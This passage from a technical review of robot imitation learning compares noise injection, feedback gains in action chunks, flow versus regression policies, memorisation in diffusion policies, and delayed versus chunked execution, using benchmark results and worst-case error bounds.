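Some recordings should have no disturbances. Suppose x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t and the demonstrator always commands −x. Without disturbances, the robot reaches zero in one step and stays there. With disturbances of size σ in a space of many dimensions, it almost always ends up at a distance of roughly σ from zero. The learner then gets no examples at zero, where the undisturbed robot would stay, and a smooth policy can be wrong there by an amount proportional to σ², a mistake that one undisturbed recording would expose.

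With half of the recordings undisturbed, Theorem 2 gives

execution error ≤ K × H × (on-expert error) / σ²,

where K is a constant that does not depend on H. The error grows at most in proportion to the task length, whether or not the system is stable without the demonstrator. The theorem requires smooth dynamics, smooth policies, a demonstrator who can recover from small errors and a σ below a fixed limit. Up to that limit, larger disturbances give a better bound.

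Zhang and colleagues compared their noise-injection procedure with DAgger and with DART, a 2017 method by Laskey and colleagues that adjusts the noise over several rounds to match the trained policy's errors. The demonstrators were policies trained by reinforcement learning, and each episode lasted 300 steps. All three methods used the same number of demonstrations. DAgger and DART collected them over five rounds, while noise injection collected them all at once.

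On HalfCheetah, simple noise matched DAgger and DART when it was large enough. On Humanoid, a simulated walking figure, simple noise gave reliable gains, while DAgger and DART sometimes did worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the poor states that early DAgger policies reached and to DART's aggressive noise shaping. The comparison slightly favours simple noise, because they tried five noise levels on HalfCheetah and three on Humanoid, and someone with one physical robot might not be able to test that many.

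Once the data contained enough disturbed recordings, the share of undisturbed ones made little difference. With 50 demonstrations, noise also helped on Tool Hang, although it makes long chunks harder to predict. A policy that predicts 32 actions at once cannot predict which disturbances will occur during the chunk, so the demonstrator's corrections look like random variation in the target. Zhang and colleagues warn that equal noise in all directions may be unsuitable for highly dexterous robots.

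The right amount of noise is hard to guess, so Wang and Kantor (2026), in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, estimate it from a trained diffusion policy. They run the policy on observations from recorded corrections and compare its predicted chunks with the expert's actions to get the shape of the noise. To set its size, they let the policy control a simulated robot while steering it towards the recording by adding noise to the expert's chunk and having the policy remove it. They then estimate how far the policy would drift without the steering. Finally, a program creates disturbed states around the recorded corrections and computes smooth paths back, so the expert does not have to work on a shaking robot.

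They tested this on a simulated three-link arm, with a path planner as the expert. After five rounds, HG-DAgger reached 87.3 per cent success and the calibrated version 89.3, within a fraction of a point of the best fixed noise level. That best level fell as the policy improved, from between 8 and 16 times the usual movement per step in the first round to between 2 and 4 times by the fourth. On a harder task, reaching a lever in a cluttered engine bay, HG-DAgger scored 57.4 and 58.1 per cent in its two rounds, and the calibrated version 68.8 and 63.4.

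### Putting feedback inside the chunk

An earlier guarantee dealt with instability by changing what the policy outputs. Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning*, train a diffusion policy to produce a chunk of small controllers. Each one contains a planned action ū, a planned state x̄ and a feedback gain K, and the robot executes

u = ū + K(x − x̄).

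If the plan puts the gripper at 10 millimetres, the gripper is actually at 12 and the gain K is −0.5, the controller subtracts 1 from the planned action. The policy still observes only once per chunk, but the controller corrects the robot at every step. The gains can come from the robot's existing position control or be calculated with a simulator that provides derivatives of the physics.

This allows a much more general demonstrator than the one Zhang and colleagues consider. The demonstrator can rely on memory, choose freely between left and right, and need not be a rule that stabilises the robot, because the added controllers do that. The informal version of the theorem bounds the probability that the learner's and the demonstrator's runs differ by ε or more:

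probability ≤ constant × (Hε + Δ/ε²).

Here Δ is the distance between the learner's and the demonstrator's action distributions, summed over the task. With Δ = 10⁻⁶, H = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bracket equals 0.11. With the same Δ and H = 100, no choice of ε brings it below about 0.4. The bound avoids exponential growth but is small only when the policy is very accurate.

The proof also uses noise, but differently from noise injection. As was already common, Block and colleagues add noise to the recorded states during training and leave the actions unchanged. They then add the same noise to the observations when the robot runs. Near a point where the demonstrator sometimes turns left and sometimes right, the noise makes the chance of turning left change gradually with the state, so a small error in the state cannot abruptly change how the robot behaves.

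They tested the idea on a simulated quadrotor (a flying robot with four rotors) that moves in a plane. Its commands are thrust and torque, which do not steady the robot on their own. Adding gains improved the reward at every noise level and for every number of demonstrations they tried (1, 3, 5 and 10). A policy trained on one demonstration with gains and strong noise beat a policy trained on ten without gains or noise, although the one-demonstration policy's results varied widely between training runs. Without gains, noise quickly made performance worse.

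The later theorem by Zhang and colleagues does not require learned gains or noise at run time if the arm already follows position commands. Both results require something other than the learned policy to correct the robot's deviations during a chunk.

### Measuring whether errors shrink

*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, from October 2026, tests that assumption directly on twelve simulated tasks from three benchmarks. A separate diffusion policy was trained for each of six tasks, and GR00T N1.5, a vision-language-action model, was trained for four kitchen tasks. The other two tasks had only demonstrations.

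The study disturbed one action in a replayed sequence, as the previous section described, by changing its movement part by about as much as a trained policy errs on demonstrations it has not seen. It repeated this eight times per state and fitted a rate λ such that the gap between the disturbed and undisturbed runs after j steps is roughly proportional to e^(λj). A negative λ means that errors shrink. The study counted an error as growing or shrinking only if the fitted rate implied at least a twofold change over the measured period and the eight repetitions agreed well enough on the sign of λ.

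As the previous section reported, errors seldom clearly shrank during replay from the demonstrators' states. At the median state, λ was between 0.007 and 0.026 depending on the task, so the gap grew to 1.2 to 1.9 times its original size after 24 steps. Among the four Robomimic tasks, λ was lowest for picking up a can and highest for Tool Hang. Results were similar from states that the policies reached, so the policies were not drifting into regions where errors behave differently.

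The author then let the trained policy choose a new action at every step after the disturbance, using the same random draws in the disturbed and undisturbed runs. This replanning often prevented clear error growth but rarely made the error shrink. In each task, the error clearly shrank in between 3 and 88 states and did not in hundreds of others. In almost no states did an error grow during a replayed chunk but shrink under replanning. The author concludes that for robots to recover from errors, training should include disturbed states and the corrections they need, as noise injection does.

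Error growth in the first few steps does not contradict Zhang and colleagues, whose definition of stability includes the constant C, which allows an error to grow before it fades, as it does in system 1. If the commands are relative movements, a single disturbed command could produce the measured rise and plateau without any instability, because the arm would take a few steps to reach the displaced target and then stay displaced.

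A more serious problem for the theory is that the error did not shrink later. An error that persists for 24 steps behaves as if ρ were close to 1, in which case the theory requires a very long chunk or no chunk length is enough. The measured rates also varied between states of the same task, but the proof uses a single ρ. The assumption may hold when a chunk moves the gripper through free space but fail when it pushes a part into a hole.

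The proof still gives a weaker guarantee at ρ = 1. Take C = 1 and L = 1, and suppose that the real system preserves every error while the policy's internal plans still converge at a rate of 0.8 per step. The gap can then grow by a factor of at most 6 per chunk, however long the chunk is. Over 400 steps, four chunks of 100 actions limit the growth to a factor of 1,296, whereas a single-step policy could double the gap at every step. Long chunks therefore still reduce the worst case by giving the policy fewer chances to amplify its own errors, but the robot no longer recovers from those errors.

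This may be closer to what happened on Tool Hang, where executing chunks helped although errors grew more often than they shrank. The October study cannot settle this, because it followed one disturbance at a time and did not measure how errors from successive chunks add up. Its author suggests that a short chunk may end while an error is still growing, whereas a longer one continues into the plateau and spreads the same initial growth over more steps. The explanation by Lazzati and colleagues does not require errors to shrink either. They argue that an earlier observation is more reliable because the robot has had less time to drift.

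## Do generative policies beat regression? A comparison on 28 benchmarks

Pan and colleagues trained each network twice, once as a flow policy and once as a regression policy, with the same inputs and action chunks, to isolate the effect of generating actions from noise. The group includes Max Simchowitz, who also worked on the lower bound and the chunking proof in the two previous sections.

### The same network, trained two ways

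A flow network receives an observation, a partly noisy chunk and the noise level τ. Pan and colleagues turned it into a regression policy by replacing the noisy chunk with zeros, fixing τ at 0 and training the network to output the recorded chunk. The flow policy started from random noise and produced each chunk in nine steps, because more steps did not help.

For most tasks, the comparison used three networks of about 20 million parameters each: the convolutional network and the transformer from Diffusion Policy, and a newer transformer designed for diffusion policies. The 28 benchmarks are all simulated. The policy receives exact object positions in some, and camera images or point clouds (sets of 3D points on the visible surfaces) in others. The last group, LIBERO, has 130 tasks with written instructions, and the comparison there used fine-tuned versions of π0, the vision-language-action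 model described earlier.

The table gives success rates on some tasks with exact positions as input. "Best" is the highest score that any saved version of the three networks reached. "Average" is the mean score of the last five saved versions of each network, taken over all three networks.

| Task | Flow, best (%) | Regression, best (%) | Flow, average (%) | Regression, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
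| Can | 100 | 100 | 99 | 98 |
| Square | 100 | 100 | 92 | 87 |
| Square, demonstrators of mixed skill | 90 | 94 | 76 | 65 |
| Push-T | 98 | 95 | 93 | 87 |
| Kitchen, four objects | 100 | 98 | 96 | 90 |
| Transport | 88 | 68 | 69 | 50 |
| Transport, demonstrators of mixed skill | 52 | 28 | 34 | 14 |
| Tool Hang | 86 | 68 | 66 | 46 |

With the best network for each method, regression keeps up with flow on every benchmark except Transport and Tool Hang. When results are averaged across networks, flow also leads by 5 to 10 points on Square, Push-T and Kitchen. A regression policy can therefore match a flow policy on these three tasks, but it depends more on a good choice of network.

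The choice of network architecture often mattered more than the training method. On Tool Hang, the convolutional network trained by regression averaged 64 per cent, while Diffusion Policy's transformer trained as a flow policy averaged 54 per cent. Chunk length also mattered, and regression with long chunks could beat flow with short ones.

With images as input and the best networks, the gap on Tool Hang widened, with flow at 78 per cent and regression at 44. On Transport, regression led, 94 to 84. Pan and colleagues attribute the remaining gaps to the need for high precision, which fits Tool Hang, an insertion task, better than Transport. On the six point-cloud tasks, neither method led consistently, and the differences were about as large as the variation between training runs. On LIBERO, flow led by 5 points on one group of tasks and by less than 4 on two others, and trailed by 1 on the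 fourth.

Part of the remaining gap comes from the loss function. Switching regression from squared to absolute error, the loss ACT uses, raised its average on Tool Hang from 37 to 65 per cent with one of the transformers. The change helped the other transformer much less and did not help the convolutional network. Flow still did better than regression with either loss.

### Three tests for several good actions

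Diffusion policies became popular largely because they can choose to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, whereas regression averages the two. Pan and colleagues ran three tests of whether this ability explains the remaining gap.

They first picked states where several actions should be good: a Push-T state in which the tool can go around either side of the block, the start of a Kitchen episode, and the moment before insertion in Tool Hang, where human demonstrators pause for varying lengths of time. They sampled many action chunks from the flow policy in each state and plotted them. In every state the chunks formed a single cluster, and in Push-T they all went around the same side. Chi and colleagues had shown a Push-T state where Diffusion Policy used both sides, so the behaviour may depend on the state or on training time.

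The second test changed how the flow policy picks its action. The policy normally starts from random noise. Pan and colleagues tried starting it from zeros and, separately, executing the average of 64 random samples. If the samples contained both left and right turns, the average would run into the obstacle.

| Action executed | Push-T (%) | Kitchen (%) | Tool Hang (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample started from zeros | 97 | 99 | 78 |
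| Sample started from random noise | 97 | 99 | 80 |
| Average of 64 samples | 95 | 97 | 76 |

Averaging lowered performance by at most 4 points. However, these two tests measure the trained policies' behavior, and a policy may produce only one action per state even if its demonstrators took several.

The third test therefore removed the variation from the data. Pan and colleagues collected new Tool Hang demonstrations from the successful episodes of a trained flow policy that always started from zeros. Flow still beat regression on this data, by 72 per cent to 64, compared with 78 to 58 on the human recordings. They conclude that multimodality cannot explain all of flow's advantage.

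Multimodality may still explain part of the gap, which fell from 20 points to 8. In another set of runs with networks half the size, the gap fell from about 29 points to 15, averaged over the three networks. Human recordings also differ from a flow policy's in other ways, because people pause and hesitate. The new demonstrator was a flow policy too, which may have made it easier for another flow policy to copy.

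Flow policies did not produce more varied behavior over whole episodes either. In Kitchen, where the demonstrators operated the objects in many different orders, the regression policy produced about as many different orders as the flow policy over 1,000 episodes. The regression policy always outputs the same action chunk for the same observation, but small differences in the starting position lead it to different objects.

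A policy like that has to change its action sharply between nearly identical observations. One might expect a flow policy to do this better, because it runs its network many times. Pan and colleagues prove that it gains little if the good actions for each observation form a single peak. Suppose that the flow's velocity changes by at most L per unit of change in the observation. With infinitely many steps, the final action then changes by at most

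L × √(1 + 1/κ),

where κ measures how narrow the peak is. For a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, 1/κ is 0.01 and the factor is 1.005, so repeated steps add almost no sharpness.

On Tool Hang, the flow policy had a measured sensitivity of 1.41, against 1.71 for the regression policy. Lower sensitivity helps against compounding error, because a policy that overreacts to a small deviation can amplify it.

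### A policy with two steps

If the main advantage of flow policies is not choosing between alternatives, it must come from something else in their training. A flow policy learns a whole distribution of actions, adds noise to its network's input during training, and computes its output in several steps, each with its own training target. To separate the effects of these features, Pan and colleagues built the minimal iterative policy (MIP), which keeps the noise and the repeated steps but does not learn a distribution.

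MIP runs the network π_θ twice. For a recorded chunk A, observation O and random noise η, its training loss is

L(θ) = E[ ‖π_θ(O, 0, 0) − A‖² + ‖π_θ(O, 0.9A + 0.1η, 0.9) − A‖² ].

The first term is ordinary regression. In the second, the network receives the right answer, slightly shrunk and blurred, and has to restore it. At run time there is no right answer to blur, so the network uses its own first guess, without noise:

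Â₁ = π_θ(O, 0, 0), then Â₂ = π_θ(O, 0.9Â₁, 0.9).

If a chunk contains a single number with a recorded value of 0.50, and the noise is −0.4, the second term feeds the network 0.45 − 0.04 = 0.41 and trains it to output 0.50. Over many noise draws, the training inputs are scattered around 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the network's first prediction on the robot is 0.47, the second run receives 0.423, which is well within the range of its training inputs, and can correct the prediction.

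MIP could not handle the obstacle where −1 and +1 are equally good actions. Squared error makes its first guess 0, the average of the two. The second run receives that 0, which is equally close to both actions, so it outputs 0 again. If a benchmark often required such a choice, MIP should do worse than flow there.

It did not. On Tool Hang with exact positions, the average success rates were:

| Training method | Noise during training | Repeated, supervised steps | Success (%) |
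|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | No | No | 46 |
| Straight flow | Yes | No | 54 |
| Residual regression | No | Yes | 33 |
| MIP | Yes | Yes | 74 |
| Flow, nine steps | Yes | Yes | 66 |

MIP also scored within a few points of flow on Transport, Push-T and Kitchen, and on the LIBERO tasks with π0. Straight flow feeds noise to a regression network but trains it for only one step, and running it three or nine times did not help. Residual regression repeats the computation without noise. It scored 54 per cent instead of 33 in a separate comparison on Tool Hang, so its exact rank is uncertain. In that comparison MIP scored 80 per cent, and removing the training target for its first step cut this to 42.

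Pan and colleagues attribute the need for noise to a small-scale form of compounding error. If the second step trained only on perfect inputs, the first step's errors would give it inputs it had not seen in training. Noise widens the range of inputs it can correct, as disturbing the demonstrator does for a robot. Without noise, the network could also learn to divide its input, exactly 0.9A, by 0.9 and ignore the observation. On the robot, it would then repeat its first guess.

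MIP was not always reliable. With image inputs and Diffusion Policy's transformer, its average success rate on Square fell to 4 per cent, although its best checkpoint reached 90 per cent.

A good policy may not need repeated steps. *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning* (2026) introduces HT-Policies, a regression method that runs its network once. Over nine Robomimic tasks and Push-T, its best checkpoints scored 91.3 per cent and its later checkpoints averaged 85.5. The equivalent figures for MIP, copied from Pan and colleagues' tables, are 91.5 and 86.1. MIP's results therefore show that its combination of ingredients is enough to match flow, but not that every good policy needs it.

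### Staying close to recorded actions

Regression, flow and MIP predicted the demonstrators' actions about equally well on recordings not used in training. With the newer transformer, regression had a lower error than flow (0.063 against 0.080) but succeeded in 20 per cent of attempts at Tool Hang, compared with 76 per cent for flow. Prediction error on the demonstrations does not explain this difference, so Pan and colleagues looked at states the demonstrators had not visited.

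They argue that flow policies and MIP have better "manifold adherence": in an unfamiliar state, their actions stay closer to the kind of action that demonstrators took nearby. To create unfamiliar states that are physically possible, they added a little noise to a recorded action and let the simulator carry it out. They then found the training states nearest to the new one and collected the chunks recorded there as the columns of a matrix B. The off-manifold error of a predicted chunk a is its distance from the closest weighted combination of those chunks:

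off-manifold error = min over c of ‖a − Bc‖,

where c is any list of weights. If the neighbours' actions are (1, 0) and (2, 0), a prediction of (1.5, 0.3) has an error of 0.3. On 32 Tool Hang states, flow and MIP had lower off-manifold error than regression and straight flow.

Such a tendency would limit compounding error because a mistake does less harm when the next action is still sensible. In a Push-T example, a flow policy that took few steps sent the tool straight into the block, while one that took more steps sent it around the side. In a precise insertion, a gripper that approaches the hole a little slowly will still get there, but one that drifts sideways will jam. If demonstrators' actions vary mainly in harmless ways, a policy that stays within that variation avoids the harmful errors. Pan and colleagues offer this as a conjecture and do not know why repeated steps would encourage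 this tendency. A linear model they analysed did not reproduce the effect.

The measure also misses some errors. In the example above, a prediction of (5, 0) has an error of zero, though it is far larger than any recorded action. The measure also does not show whether an action corrects a deviation. In the two-system example from the lower bound, a policy that pushes against p and one that pushes with it both score perfectly as long as the second action component stays at zero, although only the first is safe in system 1.

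VINN, the nearest-neighbour method from the ACT experiments, also shows in practice that staying close to recorded actions is not sufficient for an insertion, though it may be necessary. It outputs a weighted average of the chunks recorded at the five most similar states, so by this measure it can hardly leave the manifold. Yet Pan and colleagues found that it succeeded at Tool Hang in at most 12 per cent of attempts with chunks of 16 actions, and in none with single actions.

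Other evidence does suggest that flow training helps in unfamiliar conditions. *Action-to-Action Flow Matching* (2026) compares regression and flow matching, with otherwise identical components, on a simulated box-closing task with 100 demonstrations. The flow version was much more robust to changes in the environment, and the regression version failed to generalise to unseen scenes.

### Where sampling does matter

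The case against multimodality relies on benchmarks that may contain little of it. With high-dimensional observations and at most a few hundred demonstrations per task, two recordings almost never contain the same observation followed by different actions. The data therefore fit a demonstrator who reacts sharply to tiny differences between observations as well as they fit one who chooses freely among actions.

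Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, tested what happens when the training data include several actions for the same observation. They began with an artificial task in which the demonstrator picks an action from one of four equally good ranges. Each training set had 1,000 examples, made up of 1,000 observations with one action each, 100 with ten each, or 10 with 100 each.

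With one action per observation, the diffusion policy learned only the range it had seen for that observation, and drawing 100 samples instead of 10 produced almost no actions from the other ranges. With 100 actions per observation, it used all four ranges evenly. The difference disappeared with training sets of 100,000 examples, because the policy could then learn the other ranges from neighbouring observations.

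They then simulated a robot that unloads four boxes from a truck. At about one in ten steps, they asked the demonstrator, a planning program, for ten different continuations from the same state. They trained one policy on this data and a second on the same number of examples from ordinary recordings. In one test state, the first policy's ten samples covered three of the four possible grasps, while the second policy's samples all approached the same box.

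The variety helped most when a simulator tried ten sampled actions and the robot carried out the best one. The policy trained on ordinary recordings still performed far worse, even with 100 samples to choose from. Collecting the richer data took about 30 times as much computation, and it requires a demonstrator that can respond repeatedly from the same state.

Variety also helps further training. *OGPO* (Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2026) improves generative policies by trial and error. It keeps some randomness in the actions, mainly in directions that don't affect the estimated reward, so the robot can keep exploring as it improves.

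Regression clearly fails when the data often contains several valid actions that are far apart. *Diffusion-2BC* (Machado and Antonelo, 2026) used a task called Claw, in which the policy sees an image of one or more toys and must pick a point on any of them. Across the 20,000 training images, the average of two good points often falls on empty background. The mean distance from the chosen point to the nearest toy was 4.02 for regression and 0.68 for diffusion.

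Their driving experiment is harder to interpret. A program recorded 34 routes through a simulated town, and the policies then had to drive without being told which way to turn. In the training town, the regression policy travelled an average of 125 units before a serious mistake and the diffusion policy only 52. In a new town, the diffusion policy averaged 166 units and the regression policy 71. Adding a regression loss to the diffusion policy's training raised its averages to 305 in the training town and 384 in the new one. However, each architecture had only one or two trained models, and the original diffusion policy's runs in the new town ranged from 7 to 364 units. The policies also chose one action at a time, so the diffusion policy could switch direction at every step of a turn, which action chunks would have prevented.

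A diffusion policy does not always reproduce every mode in its training data. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports that, on tasks with four demonstrated ways of acting, ordinary diffusion policies left some of them out entirely. Changing how training pairs noise with recorded actions restored the missing ones.

In the *ALOHA Unleashed* results described earlier, diffusion won at hanging shirts, with thousands of demonstrations, and regression won on a simulated task with few demonstrations. This fits the idea that alternative actions matter once the data are dense enough to show them. But hanging a shirt also takes precision, which could explain diffusion's win instead.

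### Replaying the recordings

If each observation comes with one action, a diffusion policy can do well by memorising the pairs. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, propose that this is what happens. They trained a diffusion policy to grasp a cup, using 30 demonstrations with the cup in a different place each time. They then compared its output with the recorded sequences by a similarity score:

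S = 1 − (distance to the closest recording) / (distance between the two closest recordings).

If the output is 2 millimetres from the closest recording, and that recording is 40 millimetres from the next, S is 0.95. If the output is halfway between the two recordings, S is 0.5.

The scores stayed close to 1. When the cup stood between the training positions, the policy followed one of the neighbouring movements instead of blending them. When the scene camera's image was replaced with a picture of a cat or a dog, the policy still produced a recorded grasp.

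He and colleagues then built a lookup table that turns the camera images and gripper position into a short code, finds the most similar code in the recordings and replays the actions stored with it. The table matched the diffusion policy's 100 per cent success on the robot, and took about 9 milliseconds per prediction instead of 2.65 seconds. But in that test the cup stood at the 30 training positions, where replaying a recording is the right strategy. The data also had only one demonstration per position, which encourages memorising.

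A diffusion policy that minimised its training loss exactly would memorise its data. With a finite set of recordings, the best possible noise estimate guides every sample back to a recorded action, as happened in every run of the hand-worked obstacle example. A trained network produces new actions only because it doesn't learn this estimate exactly.

Mishra and Manchester (2026), in *Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies*, used the exact formula as a policy, without a network. At each denoising step, the policy takes a weighted average of recorded chunks, with more weight on those whose observations and actions are closer to the current ones, plus some deliberate smoothing. Preparing it took half a second, compared with over four hours to train a network.

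Blending nearby recordings scored 80 per cent on Square, 59 on Transport and 20 on Tool Hang, while replaying the nearest recording scored 14, 1 and 7. Diffusion Policy's transformer had reached 89, 84 and 87 on the same tasks. Blending therefore explains much of the transformer's performance on Square but very little of it on Tool Hang.

Replaying absolute positions from the nearest recording helps a robot that has drifted, because the motor controllers pull the arm back onto the recorded path without the policy needing an example of a recovery. But if the cup stands 15 millimetres from its recorded position, the gripper still goes to the recorded position. A wide gripper may still grasp the cup, but the same error would make a peg miss its hole.

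A policy that replays stored movements also gives no sign that a scene is unfamiliar, since its movements look as competent in front of a picture of a cat as in front of a cup. The lookup table can detect unfamiliar scenes because it measures how far the current observation is from every stored one. He et al. set a threshold beyond which the robot falls back on a safe behaviour. At the stricter setting, the image-only version flagged every altered scene as unfamiliar, including several in which the stored movement would still have been correct.

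## Can a delayed policy replace action chunking? Tests on LIBERO and Robomimic

Generating actions from noise explains only part of the success of recent robot policies, so much of the credit goes to executing actions in chunks. A robot that executes chunks makes fewer decisions and acts on older observations. Zhao and colleagues thought chunks help because the robot makes fewer decisions. To separate the two effects, Lazzati and colleagues built policies that act on old observations but still make a new decision at every step.

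### Running a chunking policy with a delay

The simulated experiments start from a diffusion policy that predicts 20 actions from one observation. Usually, the robot executes the first few actions and then predicts again. The same network can act as a delayed policy if it is given the observation from d steps ago. The robot then executes only action d + 1, the one predicted for the present moment, and discards the other 19. At the next step, it repeats this with an observation one step newer.

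The table lists which observation determines the action at each step.

| How the robot runs the network | Step 5 | Step 6 | Step 7 | Step 8 | Step 9 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Chunks of four actions | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Delay of two steps | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Random delay of zero to three steps | 4 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 9 |

The chunked policy predicts every four steps, and the others predict at every step. If chunks help because the robot makes fewer decisions, a delayed policy should do no better than a single-step one. If they help because acting on older observations works better, a delayed policy should do about as well as a chunked one. The same trained network can run in all four ways, so differences in training can't explain the results.

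Most of the tests use LIBERO-90, a set of 90 tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. A single network learned all of them from camera images, with 50 human demonstrations per task. The demonstrations were recorded at 20 commands a second, so a delay of five steps lasts a quarter of a second.

### Predicting the demonstrator from old observations

Lazzati and colleagues first measured which observations best predict the demonstrator's actions. They trained on 25 demonstrations of each task and tested on the other 25. For each recorded action, they gave the network observations of different ages and measured the squared error of its average prediction. The error was lowest when the observation was about ten steps old. Every delay shorter than 18 steps gave a lower error than the current observation.

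If the demonstrators had reacted only to the present state, the current observation would contain everything relevant, and an older one could at best match it. Lazzati and colleagues therefore conclude that the demonstrators were markedly non-Markovian. But this argument considers only the information in an observation, and the experiment's results also depend on what a network can learn from 25 recordings.

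The task of opening a cabinet's bottom drawer shows where the advantage comes from. The demonstrator moves the gripper down to the handle and pauses before pulling. As with the pause over the mug, the images hardly change, so a single-step policy may pull too early or wait too long.

If the pause lasts five steps, a delay of five steps removes the ambiguity. The network then receives the first image of the resting gripper when the pull should begin. Every image of the resting gripper is therefore paired with "pull", and the last images of the approach are paired with "stay".

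In one held-out recording of this task, the single-step and delayed predictions were about equally accurate except around step 80, when the demonstrator paused and the single-step error was much higher. When the single-step policy controlled the robot, it departed from the demonstrator's behaviour at this point and reached states that no recording covered. So failing to copy a pause can start compounding error.

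### Success on LIBERO-90

On LIBERO-90, a policy that executed one action per prediction succeeded in 68.9 per cent of attempts, averaged over 15 training runs with 40 attempts per task. Executing chunks of ten actions raised the success rate to 89.2 per cent, and executing single actions with a delay of five steps raised it to 94.0 per cent. The delayed policy made ten times as many decisions as the chunked one and did better, so the gain on this benchmark does not require fewer decisions. The two policies acted on observations of similar age, five steps old for the delayed policy and 4.5 steps old on average for the chunked one.

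The delayed policy's lead over the chunked one probably has little to do with delay. In another test, Lazzati and colleagues increased the delay one step at a time from 0 to 9, then started again at 0. This policy acts on the same observations as one that executes chunks of ten, but it draws a new random sample at every step, so its ten actions come from ten different chunks. It scored 93.5 per cent on LIBERO-90, close to the delayed policy's 94.0. On four Robomimic tasks it stayed within half a point of ordinary chunking.

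This test also bears on temporal consistency, the idea that chunks help because their actions belong to one coherent plan. Mixing actions from ten separately drawn plans did not hurt performance. But like Pan and colleagues, Lazzati and colleagues found that their trained policies rarely had several distinct actions to choose from, and mixing plans is harmless if they all go around the obstacle on the same side.

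Their own example of a non-Markovian demonstrator shows where consistency would matter. A robot starts at a random point on a line of 1,000 positions and must reach either end. The demonstrator picks a direction with a single coin toss and keeps walking that way, so every recording succeeds within 1,000 steps. About 30 per cent of the recordings that pass through position 300 are moving right, because those must have started further left. A single-step policy learns to move right there with a probability of 0.3 and chooses again at every step. Near the middle it keeps changing direction, and only about 86 per cent of its attempts reach an end in time, however many recordings it learns from. Delay would not solve this problem, because a delayed policy would also choose again at every step, whereas a long chunk keeps to one choice for longer.

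Too much delay also lowers success. On LIBERO-10, another group of tasks, the success rate was 78.1 per cent with a delay of two steps, 86.7 with five, 84.1 with eight and 64.1 with fifteen. Action chunking did better at the longer lengths, with 88.0 per cent for chunks of ten actions and 88.2 for fifteen. In all four of the smaller LIBERO groups, five steps was the best delay tested, although observations about ten steps old had given the most accurate predictions on LIBERO-90.

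### Does chunking help most where people hesitate?

If the only benefit of chunking were that it copies non-Markovian behaviour, it should help most on the tasks where demonstrators behave that way. For each of the 90 tasks, Lazzati and colleagues measured how non-Markovian the demonstrator was by subtracting the prediction error at the best delay from the single-step prediction error. They also calculated the gain in success from executing ten actions instead of one.

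The gain in success from chunking was only weakly related to how much better older observations predicted the demonstrator's actions than the current one did. On several tasks, the current observation predicted those actions about as well as any older one, yet chunking still raised success substantially. Lazzati and colleagues take this as evidence that chunking also limits compounding error.

The measure of non-Markovian behaviour is crude, however. It averages the error over whole episodes, so a five-step pause in a 150-step episode barely changes it, even if that pause decides whether the attempt succeeds. It also leaves out the gripper command, so a demonstrator's hesitation before closing the gripper affects it only through the movement of the arm. Pauses may therefore matter more than the weak relation suggests.

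### What training on chunks adds

To test whether predicting chunks teaches the network more about the scene, Lazzati and colleagues compared policies trained on chunks with policies trained to output one action, again on LIBERO-90. Training on chunks helped policies that acted on the current observation but made no meaningful difference for those that acted on an observation five steps old.

A network can apparently learn as much from predicting one action five steps ahead as from predicting all 20 actions. This effect cannot explain the rise from 68.9 to 89.2 per cent, because the single-step policy in that comparison was also trained on chunks.

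### How fast errors can grow

Lazzati and colleagues also compared delay and chunking mathematically. They assume that the present state and action determine the next state by a fixed rule that never magnifies differences. Two robots that are 1 millimetre apart and receive the same command stay at most 1 millimetre apart, and a 1-millimetre difference in the command changes the next state by at most 1 millimetre. They also assume that the learned policy's action and the reward change by no more than the state does.

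Theorem 1 states that some task of this kind, with a Markovian demonstrator, has a single-step policy whose error on the demonstrator's states is at most ε but whose total reward falls short by an amount of order 2^H × ε. In their construction, the demonstrator moves straight ahead. The learner also moves sideways at each step, by ε plus its present distance x from the demonstrator's line. The distance therefore follows

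x_{t+1} = 2x_t + ε,

which gives ε, 3ε, 7ε and so on. If the robot executes chunks of k actions, it computes the sideways command once and repeats it k times, so x becomes (k + 1)x + kε after each chunk. With a delay of d steps, the command depends on an older and smaller distance:

x_{t+1} = x_t + x_{t−d} + ε.

The table gives the sideways distance for ε = 0.01 millimetres.

| Steps | Single-step | Chunks of 10 | Delay of 10 steps |
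|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.2 mm | 0.10 mm | 0.10 mm |
| 20 | 10.5 m | 1.2 mm | 0.65 mm |
| 30 | 10.7 km | 13 mm | 3.4 mm |

Delay helps because the robot has drifted less at earlier steps.

Theorem 2 gives the upper bound. Suppose the network predicts every action in its chunk to within ε on the demonstrator's states. Then the loss of reward is at most of order

(k + 1)^(H/k) × ε,

both for a policy that executes k actions per prediction and for one that acts with a delay of k steps. Theorem 3 shows that chunked policies cannot improve on this rate in the worst case. Lazzati and colleagues expect that a tighter proof would favour delay, because a delay of k steps behaves roughly like a chunk of 2k actions.

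For a task of H = 100 steps, the factors multiplying ε are:

- 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, for a single-step policy;
- 11^10, or about 26 billion, for k = 10;
- 51^2 = 2,601 for k = 50.

These are worst-case rates that leave out constants. The total reward in such an episode is at most 100, so with k = 10 the bound is informative only if ε is below about four billionths. With k = 50 it is informative if ε is below about 0.04, but executing 50 actions at 20 commands a second means acting on observations up to two and a half seconds old, and ε would probably be larger for such a long chunk. The theorems show that delay and chunking reduce the worst case by the same order, but they can't be used to predict how often a real robot will fail.

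Zhang and colleagues proved a much stronger guarantee, that execution error does not grow with H, because they assumed contracting (open-loop stable) dynamics. Lazzati and colleagues allow the gap to persist indefinitely, so each new chunk can add to it, and they do not assume that plans made from different states converge. The two results therefore do not conflict.

Under Zhang and colleagues' assumptions, a delayed policy would be safe too. With C = 1, a disturbance that shrinks by a factor of 0.8 per step, and a policy whose action changes as much as the state does (L = 1), the gap between two runs obeys

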